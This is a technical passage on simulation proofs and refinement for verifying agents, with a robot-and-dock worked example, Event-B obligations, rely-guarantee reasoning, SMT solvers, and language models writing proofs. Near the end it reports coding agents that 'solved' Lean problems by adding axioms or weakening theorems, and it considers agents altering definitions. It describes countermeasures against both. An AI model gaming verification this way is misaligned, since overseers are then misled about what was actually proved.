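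The quantifier also makes proofs harder to split. To show that $P \wedge Q$ follows from some assumptions, one can prove $P$ and $Q$ separately. This does not work for $\exists a'.\; P(a') \wedge Q(a')$, because the two proofs might use different values of $a'$. *Data refinement for true concurrency* (2013) encounters this problem with a version of forward simulation that compares whole intervals of execution instead of single steps.

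### Removing the quantifier

An abstraction function $h$ solves the problem completely. $R(c', a')$ then means $a' = h(c')$, so there is only one candidate, and the obligation for each action becomes:

$$C_\ell(c, c') \Rightarrow A_\ell(h(c), h(c'))$$

A solution to the negation of this formula is a single concrete step without a match, and SMT solvers are good at finding such solutions. Seiter and colleagues used this approach for design models in UML, a standard modelling language. They verified three successive refinements of a controller for a mechanical press, each in under 0.01 seconds, whereas the model checker ProB had taken between 6 and 334 seconds for the same refinements. All data in their encoding has a fixed number of bits, so these times are not evidence of how a solver would perform on unbounded data.

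If the relation is not a function, the user can supply a witness, an abstract state $w$ to use in place of $a'$. The conclusion of the obligation becomes $A_\ell(a, w) \wedge R(c', w)$, and the prover can check separately that the abstract model allows the step from $a$ to $w$ and that $R$ relates $c'$ to $w$. A wrong witness makes the proof fail but cannot make a false obligation provable, because the formula with the witness implies the one with the quantifier.

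*Computer-Assisted Simulation Proofs*, by Sogaard-Andersen, Garland and colleagues, gives the example of a message queue that may lose messages in a crash. In the concrete model, a crash immediately deletes any number of messages. In the abstract model, a crash only marks every message, and a separate internal step called "lose" may later delete any of the marked ones. The relation holds when the two queues are equal apart from the marks.

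To match a concrete crash, the abstract model has to crash and then lose exactly the messages that the concrete model lost. The user gave the prover, LP, this whole sequence as the witness, with a crash that marks every message followed by a "lose" step that leaves only the surviving messages, all marked. For the initial states, the witness was the empty queue. Apart from the witnesses, LP needed only a few hints about which facts to use. The proof was considerably shorter than the one on paper, although defining the data types formally took extra work.

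Whoever built the system can often supply the witness. In *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, the compiler supplies Skolem functions, which compute each abstract value from the concrete ones. The rationale is that anyone who writes an optimisation must already have a reason why it is correct. For constant folding, which replaces a calculation with its known result, the functions copy values from the compiled program, and the solver needs only basic reasoning about equality. The same approach could work for an agent whose programmer knows which abstract action each piece of code carries out.

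Some tools have no place to enter a witness. *Leroy and Blazy were right* (2022) works around this in a proof about computer memory. One of its lemmas has the form of a simulation step: if two memories are related and storing a value succeeds in one of them, then there is a memory that results from storing a related value in the other, and the two resulting memories are related. The automatic provers did not find this second resulting memory. The paper therefore turns the lemma into a function that constructs and returns the memory, with the required properties as a condition on its output. The provers then completed the proof automatically.

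Quantifiers inside the relation also make proofs harder. In the other direction, from the marking queue to the deleting one, Sogaard-Andersen and colleagues used a backward simulation whose relation contains "there is a queue such that ...", and they report that this complicated the proof. When there is a choice, it is better to write the relation with equations and functions.

### A robot and its dock

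The following example is small enough to do by hand. A robot is at distance $x$ from its dock and has charge $b$. Both are natural numbers, and initially $x = 0$ and $b = 10$. The robot must never run out of charge away from the dock. The abstract model has three states:

- *Docked*, for $x = 0$
- *Away*, for $x > 0$ and $b > 0$
- *Stranded*, for $x > 0$ and $b = 0$

It starts in *Docked*. The robot has three actions:

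| Action | Condition | Effect | Abstract steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "out" | $b \geq x + 2$ | $x' = x + 1$, $b' = b - 1$ | *Docked* to *Away*, *Away* to *Away* |
| "back" | $x > 0$ and $b > 0$ | $x' = x - 1$, $b' = b - 1$ | *Away* to *Away*, *Away* to *Docked* |
| "charge" | $x = 0$ | $x' = x$, $b' = 10$ | *Docked* to *Docked* |

No abstract step leads into *Stranded*, so the abstract model is safe. Every pair $(x, b)$ belongs to exactly one abstract state, so the relation is an abstraction function $h$. The linking requirement holds because *Stranded* is defined as exactly the situation to avoid.

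We can now substitute the effects into the obligations and replace the abstract states by their definitions.

**Initial state.** The start must be *Docked*:

$$x = 0 \wedge b = 10 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 0$$

**"Out".** The old state must be *Docked* or *Away*, and the new one *Away*:

$$b \geq x + 2 \;\Rightarrow\; (x = 0 \vee b > 0) \wedge x + 1 > 0 \wedge b - 1 > 0$$

**"Back".** The old state must be *Away*, which the action's condition guarantees, and the new one *Docked* or *Away*:

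$$x > 0 \wedge b > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x - 1 = 0 \vee b - 1 > 0$$

**"Charge".** Both states must be *Docked*, and $x$ does not change:

$$x = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 0$$

The obligations for the initial state and for "charge" are trivial. The one for "out" holds because $b \geq x + 2$ implies $b \geq 2$. (The equation $x' = x$ for "charge" matters, though. Without it, a prover could choose $x' = 1$ and $b' = 10$, which is *Away*, and the abstract model has no "charge" step to *Away*.)

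The obligation for "back" is false. At $x = 2$ and $b = 1$ the robot may move back, which leads to $x = 1$ and $b = 0$. That state is *Stranded*, and the abstract model has no step to it.

### The missing invariant

The robot can never be in the state $x = 2$, $b = 1$, because it goes out only if it will have enough charge left to return. But the obligation for "back" covers every state that satisfies the action's condition, whether or not the robot can reach it.

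To exclude such states, we need an invariant. The robot uses one unit of charge per step, so getting home from distance $x$ takes $x$ units. This suggests $b \geq x$. We may assume it before each step if we also prove that it holds initially and after each step. The initial obligation becomes:

$$x = 0 \wedge b = 10 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 0 \wedge b \geq x$$

Each of the other three gets $b \geq x$ as an extra assumption and $b' \geq x'$ as an extra conclusion. For "back", this gives:

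$$b \geq x \wedge x > 0 \wedge b > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; (x - 1 = 0 \vee b - 1 > 0) \wedge b - 1 \geq x - 1$$

All four are now provable:

- **Initial state.** $x = 0$ is *Docked*, and $10 \geq 0$.
- **"Out".** From $b \geq x + 2$ it follows that $b - 1 \geq x + 1$, which is the invariant for the new state. Since $x + 1 \geq 1$, the new charge is positive and the new state is *Away*. The old charge was at least 2, so the old state was not *Stranded*.
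- **"Back".** Subtracting 1 from both sides of $b \geq x$ gives $b - 1 \geq x - 1$, so the invariant still holds. If $x = 1$, the robot arrives at the dock. Otherwise $x - 1 \geq 1$, so $b - 1 \geq 1$ and the new state is *Away*.
- **"Charge".** The robot stays at $x = 0$, and $10 \geq 0$.

The proof for "out" uses its full condition, because $b - 1 \geq x + 1$ is equivalent to $b \geq x + 2$. With a weaker condition, the step would not preserve the invariant.

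The invariant is also tight. If the robot goes out as far as it can, it reaches $x = 5$ with $b = 5$ and gets back to the dock with no charge left.

An invariant must be true in every reachable state and also inductive, which means that every step from any state satisfying it, reachable or not, leads to another state satisfying it. The safety property itself, "$x = 0$ or $b > 0$", is true in every reachable state, as we have just proved, but it is not inductive. The state $x = 2$, $b = 1$ satisfies it, but "back" leads from there to a state that does not.

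An invariant can also be inductive but too weak. The sum $x + b$ is always even, because it starts at 10, "out" leaves it unchanged, "back" reduces it by 2 and "charge" sets it to 10. This invariant excludes $x = 2$, $b = 1$ but allows $x = 3$, $b = 1$, from which "back" leads to $x = 2$, $b = 0$, so the obligation still fails. Programs can search for suitable invariants, but here it was quicker to find one by working out why the robot always gets home.

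*Event-B Agent* gives a similar example, from an algorithm that searches a list for its smallest entry. The scanning index $i$ starts at 1 and only increases, so a step from $i = 0$ to $i = 1$ can never happen, but one obligation fails for that step. The tool repaired the model by adding the condition $1 \leq i$ to the action. For a model of an existing agent, an invariant is usually the better repair, because it has to be proved and leaves the model of the code unchanged. Adding a condition to the action puts a check in the model that the agent's code might not contain.

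### Event-B's version

In Event-B, models are called machines and actions are called events. An event has a guard, the condition under which it can occur, and what Event-B calls an action, which changes the variables. Below, $J(v, w)$ is the gluing invariant, which relates the abstract variables $v$ to the concrete variables $w$. For the robot, $v$ is a variable $s$ that holds the abstract state, and the gluing invariant is $s = h(x, b)$.

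Suppose an abstract event has guard $P(v)$ and sets $v$ to $E(v)$, while its concrete version has guard $Q(w)$ and sets $w$ to $F(w)$. Abrial and colleagues give the refinement condition in one line, where $I$ is the abstract machine's own invariant:

$$I(v) \wedge J(v, w) \wedge Q(w) \;\Rightarrow\; P(v) \wedge J(E(v), F(w))$$

The formula contains no "there exists" because the abstract event determines its own result. Users never see this formula. The tool Rodin splits it into smaller obligations, each with a name that identifies a line of the model. Abrial and colleagues want a failed obligation to make it almost obvious what to change. Generating obligations automatically also saves a lot of writing, since the 27 systems used to test *Event-B Agent* averaged 182 obligations each.

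For the robot's "back" event, the main obligations are these:

| Rodin's label | What it requires | For "back" |
|---|---|---|
| GRD (guard strengthening) | The concrete guard implies the abstract guard | If $x > 0$ and $b > 0$, then $s$ is *Away* |
| SIM (action simulation) | The abstract action allows the change | $s'$ is *Docked* or *Away* |
| INV (invariant preservation) | All invariants hold afterwards | $s' = h(x - 1, b - 1)$ and $b - 1 \geq x - 1$ |
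| WFIS (witness feasibility) | A value satisfying the witness exists | Some $s'$ equals $h(x - 1, b - 1)$ |

The last row is needed because the abstract "back" event may end in either of two states, so the user has to supply a witness for $s'$, in this case $s' = h(x', b')$. SIM, the obligation that failed before, cannot be proved without the invariant $b \geq x$. For "out", the abstract action always sets $s$ to *Away*, so no witness is needed. The check that the robot still has charge then falls under INV, which requires that $h(x + 1, b - 1)$ is *Away*.

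A witness is also needed when an abstract event has a parameter that the concrete event lacks. Rodin's handbook notes that this witness is often just an equation for the missing parameter.

A new concrete event with no abstract counterpart, such as writing the robot's position to a log, is treated as refining "skip", an event that is always possible and changes nothing. The user only has to prove that the new event preserves the invariants. If the new events must not run forever, the user also supplies a variant, typically a natural number that each new event reduces.

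Successive refinements can be chained because the composition of two simulations is again a simulation, as Meseguer, Palomino and Martí-Oliet prove in *Algebraic Simulations*. But even a small refinement can take manual work. Seiter and colleagues modelled access control for a building in Event-B, and the model's first refinement produced 14 proof obligations. Rodin proved five of them fully automatically, and several of the others needed extra hypotheses or case distinctions entered by hand.

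An Event-B witness is a formula that the prover may assume, which makes it more dangerous than a value substituted into the obligation. The Event-B wiki's *Revisiting Feasibility POs* describes an error in Rodin 2.3 caused by such an assumption. In a reduced example, the abstract machine sets $v$ to 1. The concrete machine has the gluing invariant $v = -(w \cdot w)$ and starts by choosing a $w'$ with $w' \cdot w' = -1$. No such integer exists, and Rodin's feasibility obligation (FIS) is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

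But Rodin let the prover assume both the abstract result $v' = 1$ and the witness $v' = -(w' \cdot w')$. Together they imply $w' \cdot w' = -1$, so the prover could "prove" that a suitable $w'$ exists by assuming that it does. All other obligations for the initialisation were easy to prove, because a step that cannot happen preserves every invariant. The faulty assumptions had been in the obligation generator since January 2007. The wiki concludes that, in general, the feasibility obligation must leave out both assumptions.

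### Several agents at once

So far, only the agent has changed its own state. Suppose that two purchasing agents share one account, and that each checks the price $p$ against the balance $b$ in one step and pays in a later one. For a single agent, the proof needs the invariant that $p \leq b$ between the check and the payment, and nothing the agent does breaks it. With two agents and a balance of 100, both may check a price of 60 before either pays. After both pay, the balance is $-20$, although each agent's proof was correct on its own.

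One solution is to put both agents into a single concrete model and prove an obligation for every action of either agent. This is sound, but the relation and its invariants have to describe the intermediate states of both agents together, and a change to one agent can affect the whole proof.

The alternative is to prove each agent's relation separately and state what the proof assumes about the others. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, each component has a rely condition, which describes the changes that others may make to the state, and a guarantee condition, which describes the changes that it makes itself. Both conditions exist at the concrete and at the abstract level. The proof then has four parts:

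1. When the agent takes an internal step, the relation still holds with the abstract state unchanged, and the step satisfies the agent's guarantee.
2. When it takes any other step, there is a matching abstract step that restores the relation, and both steps satisfy the agent's guarantees.
3. When the others change the concrete and abstract states in ways that the agent's rely conditions allow, the relation still holds.
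4. Each agent's guarantees imply the rely conditions of every other agent.

A lock is enough for the shared account. Each agent takes the lock before checking the price and releases it after paying. Its rely condition is that, while it holds the lock, no other agent lowers the balance or takes the lock. Its guarantee is that it lowers the balance only while holding the lock, and takes the lock only when it is free. Since two agents cannot hold the lock at once, each agent's guarantee implies the other's rely condition.

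Only one agent moves at a time, and the proof for its step uses only what was true before that step. The argument is therefore an ordinary induction along the run, and it isn't circular even though each agent's proof depends on the others behaving well.

The paper applies the method to message queues in an operating system, and its treatment of locks also applies to the account. Every step before the lock is released is internal, and the release matches the abstract "send" action. This kind of fixed table gives the prover the abstract action for each step, but the prover still has to find the resulting abstract state. The relation compares the abstract queue with the concrete queue as it was when the lock was last released. A history variable stores that earlier queue.

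Another approach replaces the second agent by a simpler model of it. Write $X \preceq Y$ for "$Y$ simulates $X$" and $X \parallel Y$ for two agents running in parallel. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the agents, $A_2$ a simple model of the second one, and $S$ the abstract model of the whole system. Then:

$$C_2 \preceq A_2 \quad\text{and}\quad C_1 \parallel A_2 \preceq S \quad\text{imply}\quad C_1 \parallel C_2 \preceq S$$

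This holds because $C_1 \parallel C_2 \preceq C_1 \parallel A_2 \preceq S$. The argument depends on two properties of simulation, as *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) notes for a rule of this type: simulations must chain together, and they must still hold when another component runs alongside. The second property requires care when components share variables. If $C_1$ reads the balance, $A_2$ must also represent the balance accurately.

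Event-B can split a model into parts in a similar way. *Refinement of Decomposed Models by Interface Instantiation* (2014) describes how each part receives external events that represent the other parts' changes to shared variables. If a refinement replaces a shared variable, its gluing invariant must be a function, $v = h(w)$. A looser relation could pair one concrete value with two abstract values, and the proofs for two agents might then rely on different abstract values.

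If agents can act at the same time, arguments that assume only one moves at a time no longer apply. *Data refinement for true concurrency* covers this case by comparing behaviour over intervals. It shows that if the state can be split into disjoint parts, each part can have its own relation and proof.

An agent's design affects how much its proof has to assume about the other agents. If the account checks the balance and deducts the price in a single step, no other agent can act between the check and the deduction. The proof then needs to assume only that the others never make the balance negative. An account that refuses every payment above the balance can enforce that assumption by itself, which matters when another company runs the other agent and nobody can inspect its code.

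## Choosing a prover and running it

The choice of program for proving the obligations depends mostly on the data in the two models. An SMT solver suits models with whole numbers and a few fixed states. Models with lists, sums or paths through a network usually need a tool that lets people add intermediate steps to the proof.

| Tool | Input | How it looks for a proof | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
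| Z3, cvc5 (SMT solvers) | Formulas with arithmetic, arrays and other built-in theories | Tries to build a counterexample | "unsat", "sat" with values, or "unknown" |
| Vampire, E (first-order provers) | Axioms and a conjecture, often with many quantifiers | Derives consequences until a contradiction appears | A proof, occasionally the result that none exists, or a timeout |
| Dafny (program verifier) | A program with preconditions, postconditions and invariants | Generates obligations and sends them to Z3 | Success, or the lines that failed |
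| Isabelle with Sledgehammer | Definitions and theorems in higher-order logic | Sends the goal to outside provers and rebuilds their proof | A proof that Isabelle has checked |
| Lean, Rocq | Definitions and theorems in type theory | People, small search programs or language models write the proof | Acceptance or an error message |

### How an SMT solver treats one obligation

Take the robot's "back" step with the invariant $b \geq x$. The solver receives the negated obligation:

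$$b \geq x \;\wedge\; x > 0 \;\wedge\; b > 0 \;\wedge\; \bigl((x \neq 1 \wedge b \leq 1) \vee b < x\bigr)$$

It then searches for values of $x$ and $b$ that make this true:

1. It treats each comparison as a switch that is on or off, and picks a setting that makes the whole formula true. Suppose it turns on $x \neq 1$ and $b \leq 1$.
2. It passes the chosen comparisons to a procedure for arithmetic. Together, $b \geq x$, $x > 0$ and $b \leq 1$ force $x = 1$, which conflicts with $x \neq 1$.
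3. It records the conflict, so that it never tries this combination again, and turns to the other option, $b < x$. That contradicts $b \geq x$.
4. No options remain, so it returns "unsat", and the obligation is proved.

Without the invariant, the arithmetic procedure finds no conflict in the second step. The solver returns "sat" with values such as $x = 2$ and $b = 1$, the same failure we found by hand.

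Quantifiers add another step. Suppose the purchasing agent's log has $n$ entries, and an invariant states that every entry is at least 1:

$$\forall i.\; 0 \leq i < n \Rightarrow \mathit{log}[i] \geq 1$$

A purchase writes the price $p \geq 1$ at position $n$. We want to show that the invariant also holds for the longer log. The negation of this goal is that some position in the new log holds an entry below 1, and the solver names this position $k$. The assumption about the old log is harder to use because it covers infinitely many values of $i$, and the solver can only work with particular instances. The instance $i = k$ is enough here. If $k < n$, the entry is an old one and therefore at least 1. If $k = n$, the entry is $p$. Both cases contradict the negation, so the solver returns "unsat".

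Solvers commonly choose instances by matching patterns. If the pattern for this assumption is $\mathit{log}[i]$, the solver creates an instance for every term of that form in the problem. Some facts keep producing new terms. If the log also records times, with $\mathit{time}[i] \leq \mathit{time}[i+1]$ and the pattern $\mathit{time}[i]$, the instance for $k$ contains $\mathit{time}[k+1]$. That term matches the pattern and leads to $\mathit{time}[k+2]$, and so on until the solver reaches its time limit.

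Pattern matching also explains why "sat" is rare when there are quantifiers. The solver may have found values that satisfy every instance it created, but infinitely many other instances remain unchecked. Unless it can show that the values satisfy the quantified formula as a whole, it has to return "unknown".

### First-order provers

Vampire and E also start from the negated conjecture, but they combine formulas rather than guess values. They derive new formulas, for example by replacing equals with equals, until they reach a contradiction. If their rules yield nothing new and no contradiction has appeared, the conjecture does not follow from the axioms. But most interesting problems have infinitely many consequences, so a failed search usually ends in a timeout. These provers are good at reasoning about quantified facts about relations such as "may delegate to" and weaker at arithmetic.

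*Automated Reasoning in the Simulation of Evolvable Systems* (Afifi, Rydeheard and Barringer, 2010) uses Vampire and two other provers on systems described by actions. (Here "simulation" means executing the description.) Each action has preconditions and a list of facts that it adds or deletes. Every step of a run requires checking that the preconditions follow from the current state and that the new state is consistent with the system's constraints. The first check needs a proof, while the second needs a model, an example that satisfies all the formulas, which one of the provers, Paradox, specialises in finding. Models are useful for simulation relations too, because an example that satisfies all the assumptions of an obligation shows that its proof is not vacuous.

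Their example, a program that takes down a tower of blocks, required 35 checks of the first kind and 29 of the second. Much of the time went into starting the prover and passing formulas to it. Storing earlier results eliminated more than 60% of the calls in most cases. Reusing results can also save calls when someone repairs one action of an agent, because the proofs for the other actions remain valid as long as the relation and the invariants stay the same.

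### Dafny and Sledgehammer

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can write a concrete action as a method whose postcondition states that the abstract model has a matching step. Dafny turns the method into formulas for the Z3 solver and shows the programmer only which lines failed to verify.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, verified 37 algorithms with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. They report that the difficulty was often that the solver, Z3, had too many facts available, even when these included all the necessary mathematics. Z3 can generate further instances from every quantified fact available to it. Their most effective remedy was to make predicates opaque, which hides their definitions from the solver but not their names, and to unfold the definitions in small separate lemmas where a proof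 needs them. In a large graph algorithm this reduced Z3's work from about 2.1 billion resource units to 144 million and removed all 36 timeouts. Hiding only some of the predicates often failed.

In a simulation proof, it may help to keep the relation and the invariants opaque and to write one lemma for each action. Another option is to send each assertion to the solver separately instead of in batches. This cut the solver's work on one reported proof by a factor of about twenty, but another proof ran out of memory until part of its context was hidden, so both ways are worth measuring.

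Sledgehammer connects the proof assistant Isabelle to outside provers. It selects facts from Isabelle's library that look relevant to the current goal, translates them and the goal into the provers' languages, and runs several provers at once. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to construct a new proof in Isabelle, which Isabelle then checks. An error in an outside prover can therefore waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq have their own automation, including programs that settle linear arithmetic, but larger proofs need guidance.

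### Formulas that cause trouble

Linear arithmetic, where variables are added, compared and multiplied by constants, is decidable. If formulas also multiply variables together, the problem is undecidable in general over the integers, while over the real numbers it remains decidable but is extremely slow in the worst case. Braking distance is a typical source of such formulas because it grows with the square of speed.

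Counts and sums cause a different problem. For the purchasing agent, we may want the invariant that the balance plus all purchases equals 100 plus all top-ups. The sum of a log has a recursive definition, so proving general facts about sums takes induction, which SMT solvers mostly do not do. But the obligation for "buy" concerns a single step, so the proof needs only the equation saying that adding an entry $p$ increases the sum by $p$, which a person can supply as a lemma.

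No set of first-order axioms exactly defines transitive closure, the idea behind "directly or indirectly". Suppose a robot stacks blocks, and no block may be above itself. We can require "above" to include "on" and to be transitive, but these axioms also allow "above" to hold between blocks in different towers. A prover may return a counterexample that depends on such an extra pair. A common workaround is to store a height for each block and require it to be one more than the height of whatever the block stands on. This rules out a circle of blocks, because some block would have to be higher than itself, and each check involves only two neighbouring objects.

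Sets of unknown size cause similar trouble. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of a Landing Gear System* (2021) translates Event-B obligations for {log}, a solver for formulas about sets. A few of these obligations would have fallen outside {log}'s decision procedures if the set of gear positions had been arbitrary, so the translation lists its three members (front, right and left). The same approach works for an agent with a fixed list of tools or rooms.

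### How much Rodin proves automatically

Rodin, the Event-B tool, first runs a fixed set of tactics and provers on each proof obligation. If they fail, the user takes over and can add hypotheses, split cases, or select which hypotheses to use. *Proof Hints for Event-B* (2012) explains that some external provers receive only the selected hypotheses.

Provers can automate much of the proof work for conventional control systems. *Modelling and Analysing the Landing Gear System* (2018) reports 619 proof obligations, of which Rodin proved 547 (88%) automatically and the developers proved 6 more interactively. The obligations left unproved came from the invariants that link the refined structure to the abstract one, so automation was weakest on the part that matters most for a simulation relation.

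Proof automation has worked less well for autonomous systems. *Self-Recovering Sensor-Actor Networks* (2010) models a network that recovers from failures, and reports many interactive proofs, which it attributes to Rodin's weak support for unions and for sets defined by a condition. The developers also had to supply values, or witnesses, by hand for many existential quantifiers. Rodin could not store a proof as a reusable script at the time, so they sometimes repeated nearly identical proofs.

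Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) had no automatic proofs in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. They modelled a car in which a simple, verified controller takes over from an AI controller before the situation becomes unsafe. Their central condition is that the distance to the target is at least $v^2 / 2b$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking rate. Event-B has no real numbers, so they used an extension of the language, and Rodin's automatic provers handle extensions poorly. Conditions like the one on distance belong to the decidable arithmetic of real numbers, so the need for manual proof was probably due more to Rodin than to the car model. Kobayashi and colleagues expect links to outside solvers to help.

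These cases are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that automation depends more on the data in a model than on whether the model describes an agent. A team can estimate how much the prover will automate by running it on one or two typical actions before modelling the rest.

Event-B models can also be checked without Rodin's provers. *pyeb* (2025) describes a Python tool that generates the refinement obligations and gives them to Z3. Unlike Rodin, the tool generates no well-definedness obligations, which require, for example, that a divisor is never zero. It relies on Z3's type checks instead, but types do not exclude zero, and in SMT solvers a division by zero has some unspecified value. This would matter for the car, whose backup controller divides by the speed to calculate how long to cruise. Kobayashi and colleagues allow that calculation only when the speed is positive.

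Event-B's logic has over 600 proof rules, and Rodin often applies several in a single step. *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (2026) presents a prover that helps users understand a proof by applying the rules one at a time and displaying the resulting proof tree. The prover can also search for proofs automatically.

### Letting a model checker find the matching steps

When one concrete step needs several abstract steps, a prover's user often has to supply the sequence. A model checker can search for it instead. This is how Ishibashi and Ogata handle the simulation relation between the alternating bit protocol and its simpler version. They start from a concrete state made of symbols that stand for arbitrary values, and run three commands in Maude for each case of each rule:

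1. Apply the rule to the symbolic concrete state to get its successor.
2. Evaluate the relation on the old concrete state and a symbolic abstract state, to confirm that they are related.
3. Search the abstract model for a state, zero or more steps away, that is related to the successor.

For example, when the receiver queues an acknowledgement, the abstract model takes no step and the relation still holds, because the relation ignores the channels. Other rules require a case split, for instance on whether a message's bit matches the one the receiver expects. A support tool does part of the splitting and runs the commands.

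The commands cannot determine whether a symbolic state is reachable, so the proof may need an invariant, as the robot's did. Suppose the sender is at message 3, and the first message in the queue has the expected bit but carries the number 7. The receiver would accept 7, but an abstract model with its sender at message 3 and empty channels cannot match that step. This queue never occurs in a real run, so an invariant has to exclude it.

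They also chain two relations, both of which people still had to devise. In the sliding window protocol, the sender may have up to 16 messages awaiting acknowledgement. The relation between this protocol and the alternating bit protocol requires the received lists to be equal but lets the concrete sender be ahead of the abstract one. Combined with the earlier relation, it carries the result from the simplest protocol to the most complicated one.

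### Language models as proof writers

Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, but writing the proofs used to take more expert time than most projects had. Language models now do much of this writing.

Jones and Knottenbelt (2026), in *IsabeLLM*, combine a language model with Isabelle's existing tools. Their program works in a loop:

1. Isabelle processes the file and reports which lemma lacks a proof.
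2. The model receives the lemma and everything before it, along with similar proofs from a database, and writes a proof.
3. Isabelle checks the proof. Where a line fails, Sledgehammer gets 60 seconds to fix it.
4. The remaining errors go back to the model, with a record of the changes so far and any counterexamples from Nitpick, a tool that looks for values that make a statement false.

They tested it on 16 lemmas about Bitcoin's method for reaching agreement, with ten attempts per lemma and at most three rounds per attempt. The average success rate was 94.4%, compared with 76.3% for an earlier version. For the harder lemmas, the model's first answer usually needed repair. The new version changed the language model, the Isabelle version and several other components, so it is hard to say which change helped most. Its database also contained proofs of a simpler version of the same theorem.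 Three of the five lemmas that sometimes failed had no counterpart there.

People wrote all 16 statements, including one that serves as the invariant for every run of the system. IsabeLLM only fills in proofs.

Larger projects have many obligations that share definitions, so the order of work and the choice of helper lemmas matter. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, October 2026) presents CoCo-Prover, which works in Lean. It keeps a graph of open goals and the lemmas they depend on. A language model, the router, chooses some goals, decides how much effort to spend, and assigns them to one of four specialists. One runs conventional proof search without a language model, another writes proofs, a third proposes helper lemmas, and the last works out why an attempt failed and how far to backtrack.

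The most relevant of the five benchmarks for simulation proofs is a set of 300 verification conditions, which are formulas much like proof obligations, from C and Why3 programs. CoCo-Prover proved between 89.3% and 95.0% of them, depending on the language model. General coding agents using the same models proved between 39.0% and 85.3%. With the cheapest model, CoCo-Prover's successful proofs cost about 41 cents each.

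The gap was much wider on a benchmark of 43 tasks from whole code repositories. CoCo-Prover solved up to 26 of them and the coding agents at most 3. The study did not compare other specialised provers on these tasks, because the ones it tested elsewhere handle only one self-contained theorem at a time. Helper lemmas seem to be an important reason for CoCo-Prover's results. On a sample of 30 problems, removing the specialist that proposes them increased the cost by 42% and reduced the number solved from 30 to 27. Helper lemmas should also benefit a simulation proof, since its obligations all use the same relation and invariants.

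The largest example that is itself a simulation proof is the multiprocessor verification mentioned earlier. Lee and Kang (2026) prove in Rocq that a processor design that executes instructions out of order allows only the behavior allowed by its specification, which executes them one at a time. The theorem covers any number of cores, any program and runs of any length. Another group had earlier presented simulation proofs for similar processors on paper, but the stated invariants were too weak to justify the steps.

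People designed the specifications, the hardware and the initial invariants, and Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proofs. Stronger models planned and coordinated, while others did the detailed work. The agents could change invariants and helper lemmas freely, but needed approval to change the specifications or the hardware design.

The proof goes through intermediate models, each of which simulates the one before it. One of them exists only because of fences, which are instructions that make later memory accesses wait. In the hardware, a fence could stop blocking later loads before the next model allowed it. The extra model records whether each fence has finished, so that both neighbouring steps have a match.

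The agents also found an error in a specification. The designers had left out a state in which a load is waiting to be sent to memory, to keep one intermediate model small. An agent showed that this omission allowed behaviour the next model excluded, and proposed restoring the state. An agent also made an error of its own when it added instructions that read and write memory in a single step. Its specification ordered their writes more strictly than the real hardware does, and the researchers had to suggest the rule that solved this.

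Dafny has produced similar results. Wesselink and colleagues' 37 verified algorithms total over 74,000 lines, and for one, an intricate matching algorithm, the human only chose the problem and watched the progress. The algorithms are all well known, so the language models had probably seen descriptions of them in training. An agent's own code, with its undocumented assumptions, may take more work to verify.

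### What remains trusted

Users don't have to trust a language model that writes a proof, because the proof checker examines every step. Isabelle, Lean and Rocq each have a small kernel that checks all proofs, including those produced by automation. Dafny has no such kernel, so its results depend on its translation and Z3 being correct.

The checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Yao and colleagues observed coding agents that "solved" hard problems by adding an axiom or weakening the theorem. They counted a task as solved only if Lean accepted the original theorem without any axioms the agent had added. Lean and Rocq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so added axioms are easy to find.

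A subtler risk is that an agent changes a definition. If "overdrawn" came to mean a balance below $-1000$, the theorem that the purchasing agent is never overdrawn would read the same but allow balances down to $-1000$. Wesselink and colleagues guard against this by locking the approved specification and every definition it depends on, so that a person must confirm any change.

How much people have to read depends on the final theorem. If it states that $P_C$ holds in every reachable state of the concrete model, they need to read only that model and $P_C$. The relation, the invariants and the abstract model are used only in the proof, so a language model can change them freely. If a separate model checker verified the abstract model, someone also has to check that the prover used the same abstract model. For the processor, the theorem states that the simulation holds, so people must also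 read the specification.

Reading the statement is worthwhile even when people wrote it. Ishibashi and Ogata say their property for the sliding window protocol excludes lost messages, but the formula only requires the received list to be a subsequence of the sent one. A receiver that got messages 1, 3 and 5 and missed the others would satisfy it. Their proof does support the stronger claim, because the received list is the same as in the alternating bit protocol, where it has no gaps.

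## What to conclude when no proof is found

A proof attempt can fail for several reasons, and only some of them indicate a problem with the agent. *Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a C program that can be verified completely, and then considers four mistakes: leaving out an assumption about the input, adding 2 to a number instead of 1, describing too loosely what a loop may change, and forgetting to supply a lemma. Each mistake makes the proof fail, but only the first two make the program and its specification disagree. With the loose description, the program is still correct, but the prover has too little information about the loop. Without the lemma, the prover is not strong enough to complete the proof.

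Simulation proofs fail for similar reasons. The table splits them a little further, because they call for different repairs.

| Cause | What the prover returns | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The relation is false, and the agent can break the property | Refuted, with values | A run reaches these values and goes on to break the property |
| An invariant is missing | Refuted, with values | No run reaches these values |
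| The obligation is stronger than needed | Refuted, with values | A run reaches these values, but the property holds from there on |
| The formula belongs to an undecidable theory | "Unknown", often quickly | The proof succeeds, or a counterexample appears, once the difficult part is gone |
| The search ran out of time or memory | "Unknown" or a timeout, at the limit | A higher limit, a smaller obligation or fewer irrelevant facts lead to an answer |

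*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) also lists faults in the prover, the solver behind it, a lemma the user supplied, or the formal description of the programming language. These are worth considering if the other explanations fail or if two solvers return opposite answers.

### The robot with a weaker guard

Suppose the programmer lets the robot go out when $b \geq x + 1$, although the earlier proof needed $b \geq x + 2$. With the invariant $b \geq x$, the obligation for "out" is now:

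$$b \geq x \wedge b \geq x + 1 \;\Rightarrow\; (x = 0 \vee b > 0) \wedge x + 1 > 0 \wedge b - 1 > 0 \wedge b - 1 \geq x + 1$$

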